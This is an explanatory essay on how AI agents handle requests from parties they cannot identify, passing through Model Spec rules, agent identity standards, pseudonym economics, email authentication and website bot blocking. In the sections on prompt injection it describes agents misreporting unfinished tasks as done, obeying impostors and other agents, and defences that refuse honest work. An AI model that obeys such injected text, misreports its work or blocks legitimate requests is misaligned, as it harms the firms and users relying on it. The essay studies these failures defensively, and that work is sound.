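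NIST warns that people who get too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without thinking, so asking the user to approve each hand-off would not solve the problem. The furniture maker could instead let a supplier's agent delegate the reading of invoices freely but refuse any change of bank details that comes through a delegate. An honest supplier would rarely need to delegate such a change, and the furniture maker could phone the supplier when it did.

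### Standards in progress and the missing numbers

NIST's concept paper on agent identity drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk on 10 November. NIST still planned a project to demonstrate how to identify agents and control their access, and it had begun a series of posts. The second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), was published on 27 October. The first project's results may be of little help with the message from the timber supplier's supposed agent, because Booth and colleagues left untrusted outside agents out of that project. In August, PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported that the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity.

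The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in October 2025 (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025). The paper covers problems that include agents delegating to other agents, agents working for several users at once, and users who tire of giving consent. In March 2026, a group at the foundation told NIST that people and agents expect fine-grained results from identity systems that are still maturing (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

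Some researchers want an agent's identity to come with a record of its behaviour. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, which other parties could use to look up information such as safety certifications. This would give them some evidence of competence, which a signature can't provide, but somebody would have to keep the records accurate. TechRadar says current standards leave open the question of an agent's reputation and track record.

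There appears to be no published figure for the share of AI agents that carry a credential outsiders can check. Fisher and McCormack report that bots produced 51% of web traffic in 2024 and that Visa's agent-payment programme had over 100 partners, but neither number measures how many agents can prove whom they represent. Fisher and McCormack also say that every major cloud platform has introduced its own identity system for agents, with no common standard, so an agent that one platform recognises may be unidentified on another. *AI Identity* describes the payment company Block as one of the first to validate a full set of identity standards in real use, which suggests that adoption was still limited in April 2026.

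A website can count how many of its visitors sign their requests, but that count includes both honest and dishonest agents. The furniture maker could roughly estimate the share of honest agents that sign by checking its records for how many of the agents whose past orders were paid for had signed.

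## How do today's AI agents treat parties they cannot identify?

When an AI agent receives a request from another agent that has no credential it can check, its response depends largely on its underlying language model. OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules telling their models to do most of what a user asks but, by default, not to take orders from outsiders. In tests, many models have obeyed outsiders anyway, and some defences against this have also blocked honest requests.

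### Who may give an agent instructions?

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by their source, an order it calls the chain of command. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Illustrative example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec | Never help anyone build a biological weapon |
| System | OpenAI's other rules and messages | Take extra care if the user is a child |
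| Developer | Whoever built the application | Order only from approved suppliers |
| User | Whoever is using the application | Order 40 oak planks by Friday |
| Guideline | Defaults that context can override | Avoid swearing |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted text, web pages and files | An email asking for payment to a new account |

These details come from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI replaced it a year later with one built around five values, which it introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), developers still direct their applications within limits OpenAI sets, and users direct the work within those limits.

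Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* lists three kinds of principal for the model Claude: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users. The full rules, in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), tell Claude to be honest and considerate towards people who are not its principals, such as the other side in a negotiation, without representing their interests. Claude should be polite to other AI agents that are polite to it, but it need not do what they ask, and it may treat them with suspicion if they turn out to be hostile.

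Both sets of rules are therefore close to default-permit for users' requests and default-deny for outsiders' instructions. OpenAI tells its models never to refuse a user unless the chain of command requires it. An instruction in an email or on a web page has no force unless somebody with authority tells the model to follow it.

A party's authority depends on the channel its message arrives through, so even an unidentified party can have some. Somebody who types into a car dealer's chat window is a user, even if the dealer doesn't know who she is. The model should help her, but not if she demands a car for $1, because the dealer's instructions outrank hers. A timber supplier that emails a furniture maker's AI purchasing agent has no authority, even if the furniture maker has known the supplier for years.

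The application's programmers choose that channel, and they can get it wrong. OpenAI notes that a user message can contain other data as well as what an end user types. If the furniture maker's software pasted incoming emails into the user's message without marking them as quotations, the model would have reason to treat a line in a stranger's email as an order from the firm. Under OpenAI's rules, if it is unclear where an instruction came from, the model should lean towards asking the user before it does anything consequential.

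### Outside text as information

Both companies want their models to treat text from outsiders as information rather than instructions. If an email asks the furniture maker to pay a new account, the purchasing agent learns that somebody wants the money sent there. The agent should decide whether to send it based on the firm's instructions.

In one example in the October 2025 Model Spec, a user pastes in an article and asks for a summary to send to her team. The article's last line is a request to forward some of her private emails to a stranger. The model should write the summary, point out the odd line and ask whether she meant it. This is better than refusing the whole job, since the summary does no harm and answering the question takes her a few seconds.

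A user can also authorize the model to follow instructions from an outside source. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on her company's internal website. An attacker has altered the page to include instructions to switch off a login protection and give outsiders control of company accounts. The model should stop and check with her, because she probably didn't mean to approve those actions.

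OpenAI asks models to judge how trustworthy a tool and any "specific endpoint or counterparty" are before using the tool. This applies even to opening a web page, since a web address can carry private data. In one example, a page offers a link for checking a user's tax status, and the link contains her social security number. The model should look for an official source instead. More generally, it should prefer actions it can undo, such as archiving emails when a user asks it to delete them.

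In October 2026, OpenAI moved this rule on side effects from root level, where nobody can override it, to user level, where users can. Mowshowitz regretted the change, although he consulted an AI model and its answer was that the change made no practical difference. A stranger still cannot switch the rule off, but a firm that wanted faster payments could tell its agent to stop asking about changes to bank details, and the agent would have less reason to refuse.

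Under the 2025 edition, a model that delegates work must make sure that every agent it delegates to stays within the scope the user agreed to and stops when told to. The 2026 edition adds that a model should not use delegation to get around a restriction. A purchasing agent can enforce these limits on helpers it starts itself, but hardly on a supplier's agent running on somebody else's computers, so it has to limit what it gives outside agents.

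The Model Spec also restricts acting against strangers by barring models from appointing themselves enforcers of the law or morality. If the furniture maker's agent suspects fraud, it can decline the request and tell its manager, but it should not warn the supplier's other customers on its own initiative. This seems right when the agent can't identify the other party, because the name on a fraudulent email often belongs to an innocent firm.

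### Claims of authority and requests for caution

By default, Claude should assume it is not talking to Anthropic and be suspicious of any unverified message attributed to the company. If a user's message includes text attributed to the operator, with nothing to support the attribution, Claude should trust that text no more than it trusts the user.

Anthropic has a similar rule for second-hand approvals. If an agent that cannot approve something itself passes on someone else's approval, Claude should treat the message only as a report that approval was given. So if the timber supplier's agent writes that the furniture maker's manager has agreed to the new bank details, the purchasing agent should confirm this with the manager. Claude should also be sceptical of appeals to urgency or special authority.

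Claude can be less wary of an unverified message that asks it to be more careful. In the constitution's example, an operator has allowed Claude to swear, but the user's message includes text that claims to come from the operator and tells Claude not to. Claude can comply without knowing who wrote that text, because the operator and the user both have the right to ask it not to swear.

That reason does not apply to every request that sounds cautious. Suppose a stranger emails the purchasing agent, "Our mailbox has been hacked, so please hold the $20,000 payment." As with the new bank details, a slight chance that the warning is genuine justifies a hold that would do almost no harm, but not one that would stop work in the workshop. An agent that obeyed every call for caution would let anybody with an email account shut the workshop down. The stranger is also not a user, so he has no right to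 ask for the hold.

OpenAI's chain of command gives an instruction authority based on its source, so a line on a web page has none, whether it would make the model more cautious or less. Other rules do favor caution. The rule about unclear sources applies to "potentially costly actions", and the model should do nothing if two root-level principles conflict, although doing nothing can also cause harm, as with the clinic's unconscious patient.

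Anthropic's advice on users' unverified claims is close to the break-even rule, because both the possible loss and its probability matter to the decision. Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would work best overall. It should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, and grant others where little is at stake even if most senders mean harm. A user who says she is a doctor can get more latitude if there is good evidence for it, though Claude should remember that people also lie about their jobs. But Claude has to estimate the loss and its probability itself, and models' estimates of their own confidence have not reliably predicted what they do.

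### Why models still obey strangers

Prompt injection works because a language model receives both its owner's orders and a stranger's email as text, and may treat part of the email as an order. In an ordinary database program, the programmer can separate commands from data, so a customer named "Delete" does not trigger a deletion. A language model has no such barrier. It learns in training which words to treat as instructions, and labels such as "user" or "tool result" help but do not guarantee that it gets this right.

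Models have become much better at telling legitimate instructions from malicious ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports scores that OpenAI published on 7 October for its GPT-6 Sol model. The model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which somebody talking to the model tries to override its rules, and 97.13% of indirect attacks, in which the instruction is hidden in outside material that the model reads. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Sol.

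The indirect score matters more for an agent that deals with strangers, and indirect attacks succeed nearly 300 times as often (2.87% against 0.01%). If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in about 24 attempts. They are not independent, since a model that resists one attack will probably resist similar ones, but an attacker can also learn from each failure. If 10,000 firms each met one such attack, about 287 would succeed.

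TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 resisted direct attacks better than earlier models. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that the company's latest models had "saturated" the commonly used robustness tests, scoring so high that the tests no longer revealed their weaknesses. OpenAI therefore trained another model to look for new weaknesses. A near-perfect score on an old test is now weak evidence that an agent is safe, because attackers can try something the test leaves out.

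These failures can do damage before anyone notices. Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could use it to extract a firm's data without the user clicking anything.

A purchasing agent that perfectly resists prompt injection could still fall for the false change of bank details at the furniture maker. The fraudster's email can state that the supplier has moved banks without containing any hidden instruction. The agent could follow every rule about outside text, believe the statement and pay the wrong account. Scores for prompt injection don't cover this failure because they measure only whether an agent follows instructions from strangers.

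### Buying from unknown sellers

Microsoft researchers tested whether agents believe sellers they know nothing about. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes their simulated market, in which customers' agents search for businesses, ask questions, negotiate and pay. The main experiments used 100 customer agents, 300 business agents, and invented data about restaurants and home repairs.

In one set of experiments, some businesses tried to manipulate customers' agents by making false claims about their own standing or popularity, playing on fears about their rivals, or hiding instructions in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, sent all their payments to the manipulative business when it used hidden instructions. The two small models also paid it more when it only made false claims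 about itself.

Two customers who give their agents identical instructions could therefore get very different protection from strangers, depending on which models the agents run on. A dishonest seller cannot easily tell which model a buyer uses, but can try the same trick on every buyer and profit from those whose agents fall for it.

Sellers could also exploit the agents without deceiving them, because every model tended to accept the first offer it received. Sellers gained 10 to 30 times more from answering quickly than from offering better quality. This would favor fraudsters, who can always quote first because they don't have to make the product. Telling an agent to collect several offers before choosing might help, and the delay would matter little when the purchase isn't urgent.

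No real money changed hands, and developers have since replaced all the models tested. The researchers released the market's software, so others can run the same tests on newer models. Claude Sonnet 4's result is a reason to expect newer models to do better, though a model that resists one set of false claims may still act on another.

### Requests from people who are not the owner

In early 2026, Shapira and colleagues tested agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and access to files, and could run commands on a computer. In some of the study's eleven cases, agents obeyed someone posing as their owner or handed over private emails. In others, outsiders gained partial control of an agent's system.

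Other failures cost the owner money without any theft. Some agents used computing resources without limit, and some became unavailable to the people they were supposed to serve. Answering one message costs almost nothing, but a stranger's agent can send messages without stopping, so a default that lets strangers ask questions needs a cap on how much work a stranger can cause.

In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that it hadn't. An owner who wants to know how her agent treated a stranger therefore shouldn't rely on the agent's own report. She can check a payment, for example, against the bank statement.

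The agents also passed unsafe practices on to one another. Even if a firm with ten agents sets strict rules for the one that reads outside email, a stranger who influences that agent may influence the other nine through it.

Models can refuse a harmful command from a person but carry it out for another agent. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tested 17 models in the July 2025 version of *The Dark Side of LLMs*. Seven carried out a harmful command when the researchers attacked them directly, and 14 did so when the request came from another agent they were working with.

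The chain of command does not support this distinction, since a message from another agent is usually a tool result with no authority. One likely explanation is that developers had trained the models mostly on attacks by users and web pages, while agents working together were still new. Developers have replaced these models too, and may have narrowed the gap as they gained experience with teams of agents.

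Adding a second agent as manager does not necessarily make an agent stricter with customers. In 2025, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its offices, and customers talked it into many unprofitable discounts. Anthropic then added another Claude agent as the shop's manager, and reported in December 2025 that the manager had approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same family of models and were probably lenient for the same reasons. The customers were mostly Anthropic staff who enjoyed testing the shop's agent, so the trial is weak evidence of how often ordinary shoppers would try the same thing.

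### When agents reject honest messages

Defences against strangers can cause false refusals, and *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides one of the clearest measurements of this. The researchers gave agents 97 office, banking and travel tasks, and combined these with attacks to make 629 test cases. They then added various defences to an agent running on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI has long since replaced, and measured how many attacks succeeded and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completed when not under attack.

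| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 69% |
| A second program that looks for attacks in outside text | 8% | 41% |
| Only the tools that the task needs | 7% | 72% |

The detector stopped most of the attacks but often flagged harmless text as an attack, which kept the agent from finishing its work. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 requests and one in 1,000 contains an attack. The detector would prevent about 40 successful attacks and make about 28,000 legitimate tasks fail, or 700 failed tasks for every attack prevented. If each failed task costs $20, the detector is worth having only when a successful attack costs more than about $14,000, so it could make sense for a $20,000 payment but not for a $2,000 order.

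Limiting the agent's tools stopped slightly more attacks than the detector did, with no loss of ordinary work. The agent chose which tools it needed before it read any outside text, so a stranger could not persuade it to use others. The method fails when an attack needs the same tool as the task. For example, an agent that has to make a payment needs a payment tool, and a fraudster can try to redirect the payment.

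*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a stricter design. One model plans the task from the user's request alone, before the system reads any outside text. Another model reads that text but can't use tools, and an ordinary program checks each step against fixed rules about where data may go. This system completed 77% of the *AgentDojo* tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The seven-point loss is much smaller than the detector's, but it equals one-twelfth of the tasks the unprotected agent completed.

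For *InjecGuard* (2024), Li and Liu wrote 339 harmless messages containing words common in attacks, such as "ignore", and ran existing detectors on them. The detectors' accuracy fell to around 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing. A detector could therefore flag an honest supplier who writes "Please ignore my previous invoice", or a security firm that writes about attacks as part of its business.

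The furniture maker would hear about few of these mistakes, but it could find some by keeping the messages its detector stops and having someone read a random sample each week. If 20 of 50 stopped messages are ordinary business, the detector is losing the firm customers.

The scores for GPT-6 Sol count only attacks, so they don't measure how many honest messages the model would reject. A model that ignored all outside text would resist every attack, but it would be useless for reading a supplier's invoice. A good test also has to include honest strangers. Liu and colleagues included them by using pairs of tasks, on which an agent that always refuses scores zero.

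### From written rules to enforced ones

OpenAI acknowledges in the October 2026 edition of its Model Spec that production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests the company released in March to measure how well models follow the document. The tests cover everything from conflicting instructions to tone of voice, so a high overall score could hide poor treatment of parties the models cannot identify.

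AI agents depart most from their written rules when another agent instructs them. The rules give an agent no reason to obey such instructions, but most of the models in the 2025 test obeyed them. Agents depart least from the rules under direct attacks, which GPT-6 Sol almost always resists. The rules are less helpful when a stranger makes a false statement, because they leave the model to judge which sources to trust, and a purchasing agent often has no evidence to judge by.

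A firm can partly compensate by enforcing rules outside the model. TechRepublic recommends that ordinary software check every tool call against the user's permissions, and that a person approve all payments, data exports, access changes and destructive actions. A stranger who persuades the model to make a payment would then still need that person's approval.

OpenAI has added similar controls to its own products. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes "dots", agents that run all the time and work across a user's apps. Users define what a dot may do on its own and can write custom rules for it, and a separate check runs before it acts. That check adds little protection against a forged email if it relies only on that same email.

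## What happens when most parties refuse strangers?

A firm that turns away one unknown supplier loses little, and the supplier can try somebody else. But if most firms follow the same rule, an honest newcomer may never get the first order that would show it is honest. Suppose a new timber company approaches 20 furniture makers. If each independently has a 10% chance of placing a trial order, the company has an 88% chance of getting at least one. If all 20 use the same purchasing agent, which makes a single decision with a 10% chance of accepting the company, that chance falls to 10%.

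Firms also have too little reason to be a newcomer's first customer. Whoever places the trial order takes the whole risk, and every later customer can use the resulting record without sharing that risk. But if firms trusted all newcomers, a cheat could pose as one by changing his name.

### Why honest newcomers pay for cheats

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much a group loses when anyone can take a new name for free. In their model, members of a large group meet in random pairs, round after round. In each meeting, both members choose whether to cooperate or cheat. A member's score depends on both choices:

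| | The other member cooperates | The other member cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Cheat | 2 | 0 |

Cheating always scores one point more than cooperating, but two cooperators do better than two cheats. Everyone can see the past behaviour recorded under each name. After every round, newcomers replace a fixed share of the members.

If nobody can change names, members can stay honest by cooperating with everyone except those who broke this rule in the previous round. A member who cheats gains one point now and loses two in the next round, if they are still playing.

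This rule fails when people can change names freely, because a cheater can return as a newcomer and escape punishment. In theory, the group could deter him by agreeing that everyone will cheat forever after a single offence, but then one person pressing the wrong key would end all cooperation. A sturdier convention is to make newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established members who sometimes cheat them, which discourages people from starting again under a new name.

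Suppose the group has 1,000 members and replaces 100 of them each round. Ignoring accidental mistakes, the model's formulas give these results:

1. Established members cheat the newcomers they meet about 58% of the time.
2. A newcomer scores about −0.05 in the first round on average, while an established member scores about 1.06.
3. The difference is 1.11 points. A cheat has a 90% chance of staying long enough to suffer it, so a new name costs him one point on average, which cancels what he gained by cheating.
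4. About 90 newcomers meet established members each round, and about 53 get cheated. Each loses two points and the member who cheats them gains one, so the group scores about 947 points instead of 1,000.

Honest newcomers therefore lose out only because others might cheat. The loss is 5.3% here, but it would be about 11% if the group replaced a fifth of its members each round. It would rise from 5.3% to 9% if established members cheated every newcomer they met, which is harsher than necessary because the milder rule already makes cheating unprofitable.

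Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group where members can change names freely and occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better than one in which newcomers accept poor treatment from established members. Established members must expect to do better than newcomers, or somebody will cheat and return under a new name. The group can't limit poor treatment of newcomers to rounds that follow an offence, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round. The least wasteful way to create the difference is to transfer points from newcomers to established members. Making newcomers start with small deals wastes more, since nobody gains what the newcomers lose.

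Members of this group can only cooperate or cheat, whereas a real firm can ask for payment first or check who somebody is. Real dues are often milder too. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear, and card traders who expected the newcomer to send his card first. The furniture maker could likewise ask new customers to pay before delivery for their first few orders. An honest customer loses a little convenience and then gets normal terms. A permanent refusal is much worse for the newcomer, who can never earn those terms.

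### Fees and lasting names

An entry fee for each new name can replace dues. If the fee is high enough, a cheat who returns under a new name pays more than he gained by cheating. Nobody has to judge who cheated, as they would with a deposit that cheats forfeit. The payment itself wastes nothing, because somebody else receives the money.

The fee is hard to set when people value money differently. Suppose a dollar is worth one point to a poor member and a hundredth of a point to a rich one, and members stay for ten rounds on average. To stop a rich member from cheating for one extra point, the fee must be about $111. That is worth about 111 points to a poor member, who can expect only about ten points from joining and will stay out. A fee low enough for the poor member to join would not deter the rich one.

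Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person a single lasting name for each community, such as an auction site or a group of support forums. A trusted issuer would check that nobody gets two, but would not learn which name belongs to whom. They explain the method with an envelope and carbon paper:

1. A woman writes her new name on a sheet of paper and seals it in an envelope with carbon paper.
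2. She signs the outside with her real name and sends it to the issuer.
3. The issuer checks that she has never had a name for this community and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies that signature onto the sheet.
4. She opens the envelope and shows the signed sheet to other members.

Encryption can do the same thing electronically. The issuer might still guess the holder's name by noting who applied just before the credential was first used, so the holder should wait a random time before using it. Some proof-of-personhood credentials have the same aim.

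With lasting names, the group can welcome newcomers and still punish cheats, and in the model almost all the lost cooperation returns. This works because members cheat anyone who turns up without a lasting name. They therefore keep punishing honest people who can't get one, as if they were cheats.

Somebody also has to decide how large a community each name should cover. A single name for all online auctions would make a bad record harder to escape than a separate name for each site would. But a single name for the whole internet would link a person's comments in an Alcoholics Anonymous forum to everything else they do online.

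### One party posing as many

A cheat can escape a bad record by changing names, and can also invent a good one by using many names at once, for example by posing as 50 satisfied customers. Douceur (2002) proved in *The Sybil Attack* that a large open network can't prevent one party from posing as many without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic conditions.

Two strangers can prove directly that they are separate parties only by doing something together that one party could not do alone. For example, a website might send all its visitors puzzles at the same time, each taking a cheap laptop a minute to solve, and reject late answers. A fraudster with 1,000 times the laptop's computing power could still pass as 1,000 visitors. If the website tests visitors one after another, a fraudster can do this with a single laptop by solving each puzzle under a new name.

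References from other members don't solve the problem. If a newcomer needs three members to vouch for them, three fraudsters who get in can vouch for as many invented people as they like. Douceur assumed a network in which every message arrives and nobody can block anyone else's, so real networks are harder to protect.

Many systems that seem to work without a central authority depend on one indirectly. A system that counts visitors by internet address, for instance, relies on the organizations that assign addresses. It can fail if those organizations change how they work, even for an unrelated reason.

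Recommendations from five unknown agents may be worth no more to the furniture maker's purchasing agent than a recommendation from one, because one fraudster can run all five. The agent should count recommendations only from separate companies that it can identify. The firm will usually learn more from one supplier it already knows than from any number of strangers.

### How email became less open

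Email providers used to accept mail from almost everyone, but now they demand proof from many senders. Jon Postel's 1982 standard let any computer send mail to any other, with whatever return address the sender chose. A student or a new business could write to anybody without permission, but a spammer could do the same under a different name each time.

Engineers later added three checks. SPF lets the owner of a domain list the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a digital signature to each message. DMARC requires the domain verified by SPF or DKIM to match the one in the visible "From" line, and lets the domain's owner say what should happen to mail that fails.

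As with other new credentials, an email sender's lack of an SPF record at first meant little, and passing the SPF check could even be a bad sign. In 2004, the security firm CipherTrust reported that more spam than legitimate mail was passing, because spammers had been quick to register SPF records.

Large providers waited two decades to require all three checks from bulk senders. Google and Yahoo began doing so in February 2024. Google defines bulk senders as those that send about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Bulk senders must also keep spam complaints below 0.3%, and their marketing messages must let people unsubscribe with one click. Smaller senders need only SPF or DKIM. Microsoft introduced similar rules for mail to its consumer Outlook addresses in May 2025.

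Google reported a 65% reduction in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, and 265 billion fewer such messages in 2024. In 2023 it had credited an earlier, looser requirement with a 75% drop. A provider with that many users can get senders to adopt a credential. The figures are weaker evidence that fraud fell, because the count drops both when a spammer gives up and when an honest company corrects its settings. A fraudster can also pass all three checks by breaking into a timber supplier's real mailbox or registering a domain with a similar name.

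A small firm that uses a commercial mail service can follow the rules fairly easily, since the service does much of the work of complying. People who run their own mail servers have had more trouble. Carlos Fenollosa, an engineer, gave up in 2022 after running his own for 23 years. He wrote that the large providers often rejected his messages or treated them as spam even though he had set up the checks, partly because they penalise whole blocks of internet addresses for the behaviour of a few senders. Neither his experience nor Google's figures show how common the problem is, since his is a single case and the figures leave out legitimate mail that never arrived.

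New bulk email senders also have to earn trust before they can send at full volume. Mail services advise them to "warm up" a new domain by sending a few messages a day and slowly increasing the number. Friedman and Resnick found this kind of slow start wasteful because nobody gains from the delay, but it does give newcomers a way in.

### Websites begin to refuse AI visitors

Websites have moved in the same direction much faster. A *crawler* is a program that collects web pages automatically, usually for a search engine. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away from certain pages, but a crawler can ignore it. Most owners were happy to admit search crawlers because search engines sent them readers. But an AI system that has collected a page may answer the reader's question itself, and the site then loses the visit and the advertising income.

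In July 2025, Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and delivers their pages, announced that it would block AI crawlers by default unless they had permission or a deal to pay. The default matters because Cloudflare manages about a fifth of the internet, according to CircleID's *Cloudflare Challenges Google's AI Dominance With New Web Content Policy*. Few owners of small sites are likely to look at the setting and change it.

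A year later, Cloudflare replaced the single block with three categories, described in *New options to manage AI traffic* (2026). *Search* covers crawlers that index pages to answer questions later, *Training* covers those that collect data for AI models, and *Agent* covers programs acting for somebody in real time. According to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*, domains added from 15 September 2026 would by default block Training and Agent visitors on pages with advertisements and allow Search, though owners could choose otherwise. The reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls*, is that advertising shows a site wants human visitors.

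Sorting visitors by what they do is better than applying one rule to all machines. A site loses little by letting a search engine list its pages, and may lose a sale by turning away a customer's shopping agent. But the categories are broad. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point*, points out that Cloudflare now writes its customers' robots.txt files by default, from three settings that can't be adjusted for individual crawlers. An owner can't use them to admit one well-behaved agent and turn away the rest.

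Google's crawler was a harder case because it collects pages for both search and AI training. Under the July plan, any site that blocked training would also have blocked Google's crawler. The Next Web (2026) reported that this mixed crawler gives Google about twice the data access of rival AI firms, and that sites blocking it risk vanishing from search results. Microsoft's and Apple's crawlers raise the same problem. On 15 September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced new controls that let sites stay in search while refusing AI training. It also announced an "Accountable" designation, part of a model shared with Google, Microsoft and Apple.

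That is a good result for publishers, if the companies keep to it. It also shows that when refusal becomes normal, a company can negotiate if publishers need it. A publisher that blocks Google may lose much of its audience, but it loses almost nothing by blocking a search company founded last month, so the new company could identify itself honestly and still be refused.

Cloudflare is also trying payment. It first introduced a charge for each page a crawler collects, then changed it to one that pays publishers when their content shapes an AI answer. Small developers can afford this more easily than a flat entry fee because the bill grows with use. But it does less than a flat fee to discourage cheats from changing names, since a new name costs nothing until somebody uses it.

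### Amazon and the shopping agents

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity disagree about whether a shop may refuse a customer's agent, and whether the agent has to say what it is. In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next.

Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. A browser normally sends websites a short text describing itself. Perplexity could have used this text to show when an agent was active, which would have let Amazon block the assistant, but it chose not to. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the text after Amazon first detected and blocked the assistant.

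Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under a federal anti-hacking law and a similar California law. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In March 2026, a judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems, but an appeals court suspended the order.

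In August, the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) cancelled it. The court reasoned that because Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's, it is the user who enters Amazon's computers, and the assistant is only a tool. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminals. It found only weak evidence that the assistant would drive customers away or create security risks, and thought a ban would "impair consumer choice".

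The ruling falls well short of giving agents a right to enter any shop. The Ninth Circuit left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The court left its decision in place in September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relied on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use passwords without seeing them.

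Amazon has a reasonable case for wanting agents to identify themselves as agents. A shop that can't tell an agent from a customer will find it hard to investigate a wrong order or notice that an attacker has taken over a popular agent. Amazon compares shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But Amazon also has commercial reasons to refuse rivals' agents, because it sells its own AI agents and earns money from advertisements that a rival's agent may skip.

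The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* reports that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. A customer may lawfully ask a friend to shop for her, and it is not obvious why she should need Amazon's permission to have a program do it.

A shop that wants agents to identify themselves has to admit some of those that do. Suppose a shop blocks every agent that identifies itself and catches 60% of those that don't. An honest agent then has a 40% chance of getting in if it hides and no chance if it identifies itself. If the shop instead admitted 90% of identified agents, identifying itself would be the better choice even for an agent that cared only about getting in. Amazon is entitled to prefer a shop without outside agents, but refusing all of them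 gives their makers a reason to conceal them.

### Who gets left out, and who decides

Requiring credentials protects people. It makes bad records harder to escape, and it rewards companies that sign their requests and look after their reputations. A site that can recognise honest agents can also offer them more. But the harm falls mostly on people and firms that would have behaved well and can't prove it.

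The largest such group is people without official proof of identity, who number about 850 million by a World Bank estimate. Many have little use for a shopping agent today, but they would find it harder to buy, sell or apply for work online if passport-based credentials became the norm on websites.

Getting approved costs small developers more per user, because much of the cost is the same for everyone. If security reviews and registrations cost $5,000 a year, a developer with 100 users pays $50 per user, while a company with a million users pays half a cent. The large company's agent may be no safer, but more sites would accept it, which would give users a reason to switch.

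As more parties demand a credential, its issuer gains power. Friedman and Resnick recognised that whoever issues lasting names would have a monopoly, because competing issuers could not stop someone from getting a second name without sharing records of who already had one. They suggested auctioning the job under a contract that fixed the price and the waiting time, with regular audits. That would limit overcharging, but applicants whom the issuer wrongly rejected would still need a way to appeal.

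An issuer's mistakes do more harm when all websites rely on it. If that issuer wrongly rejects 0.1% of 10 million honest applicants, 10,000 people are shut out of every site. If there are ten issuers that make independent mistakes at the same rate, and websites accept any of them, almost all of those people can get accepted by applying to a second one. But a cheat can also apply to all ten and, unless the issuers compare records, hold ten names by passing every check.

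Cloudflare has some of the same power without issuing identity documents, since it sorts automated visitors into categories and sets the default for each. If it puts an agent in the wrong category, the developer has to persuade one company instead of thousands of site owners. That is convenient if Cloudflare corrects the mistake quickly. Otherwise, the agent may lose access to thousands of sites whose owners never decided to refuse it.

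## What rule could an AI agent follow, request by request?

A firm that wants to avoid both paying impostors and shutting out honest newcomers can set a separate default for each kind of act. Its agent can choose the default by asking four questions about the act:

1. *Can the firm undo it?* A quotation can simply expire, but nobody can make a stranger forget a customer's address.
2. *How much could anyone lose?* This is the worst plausible loss after the firm has undone what it can.
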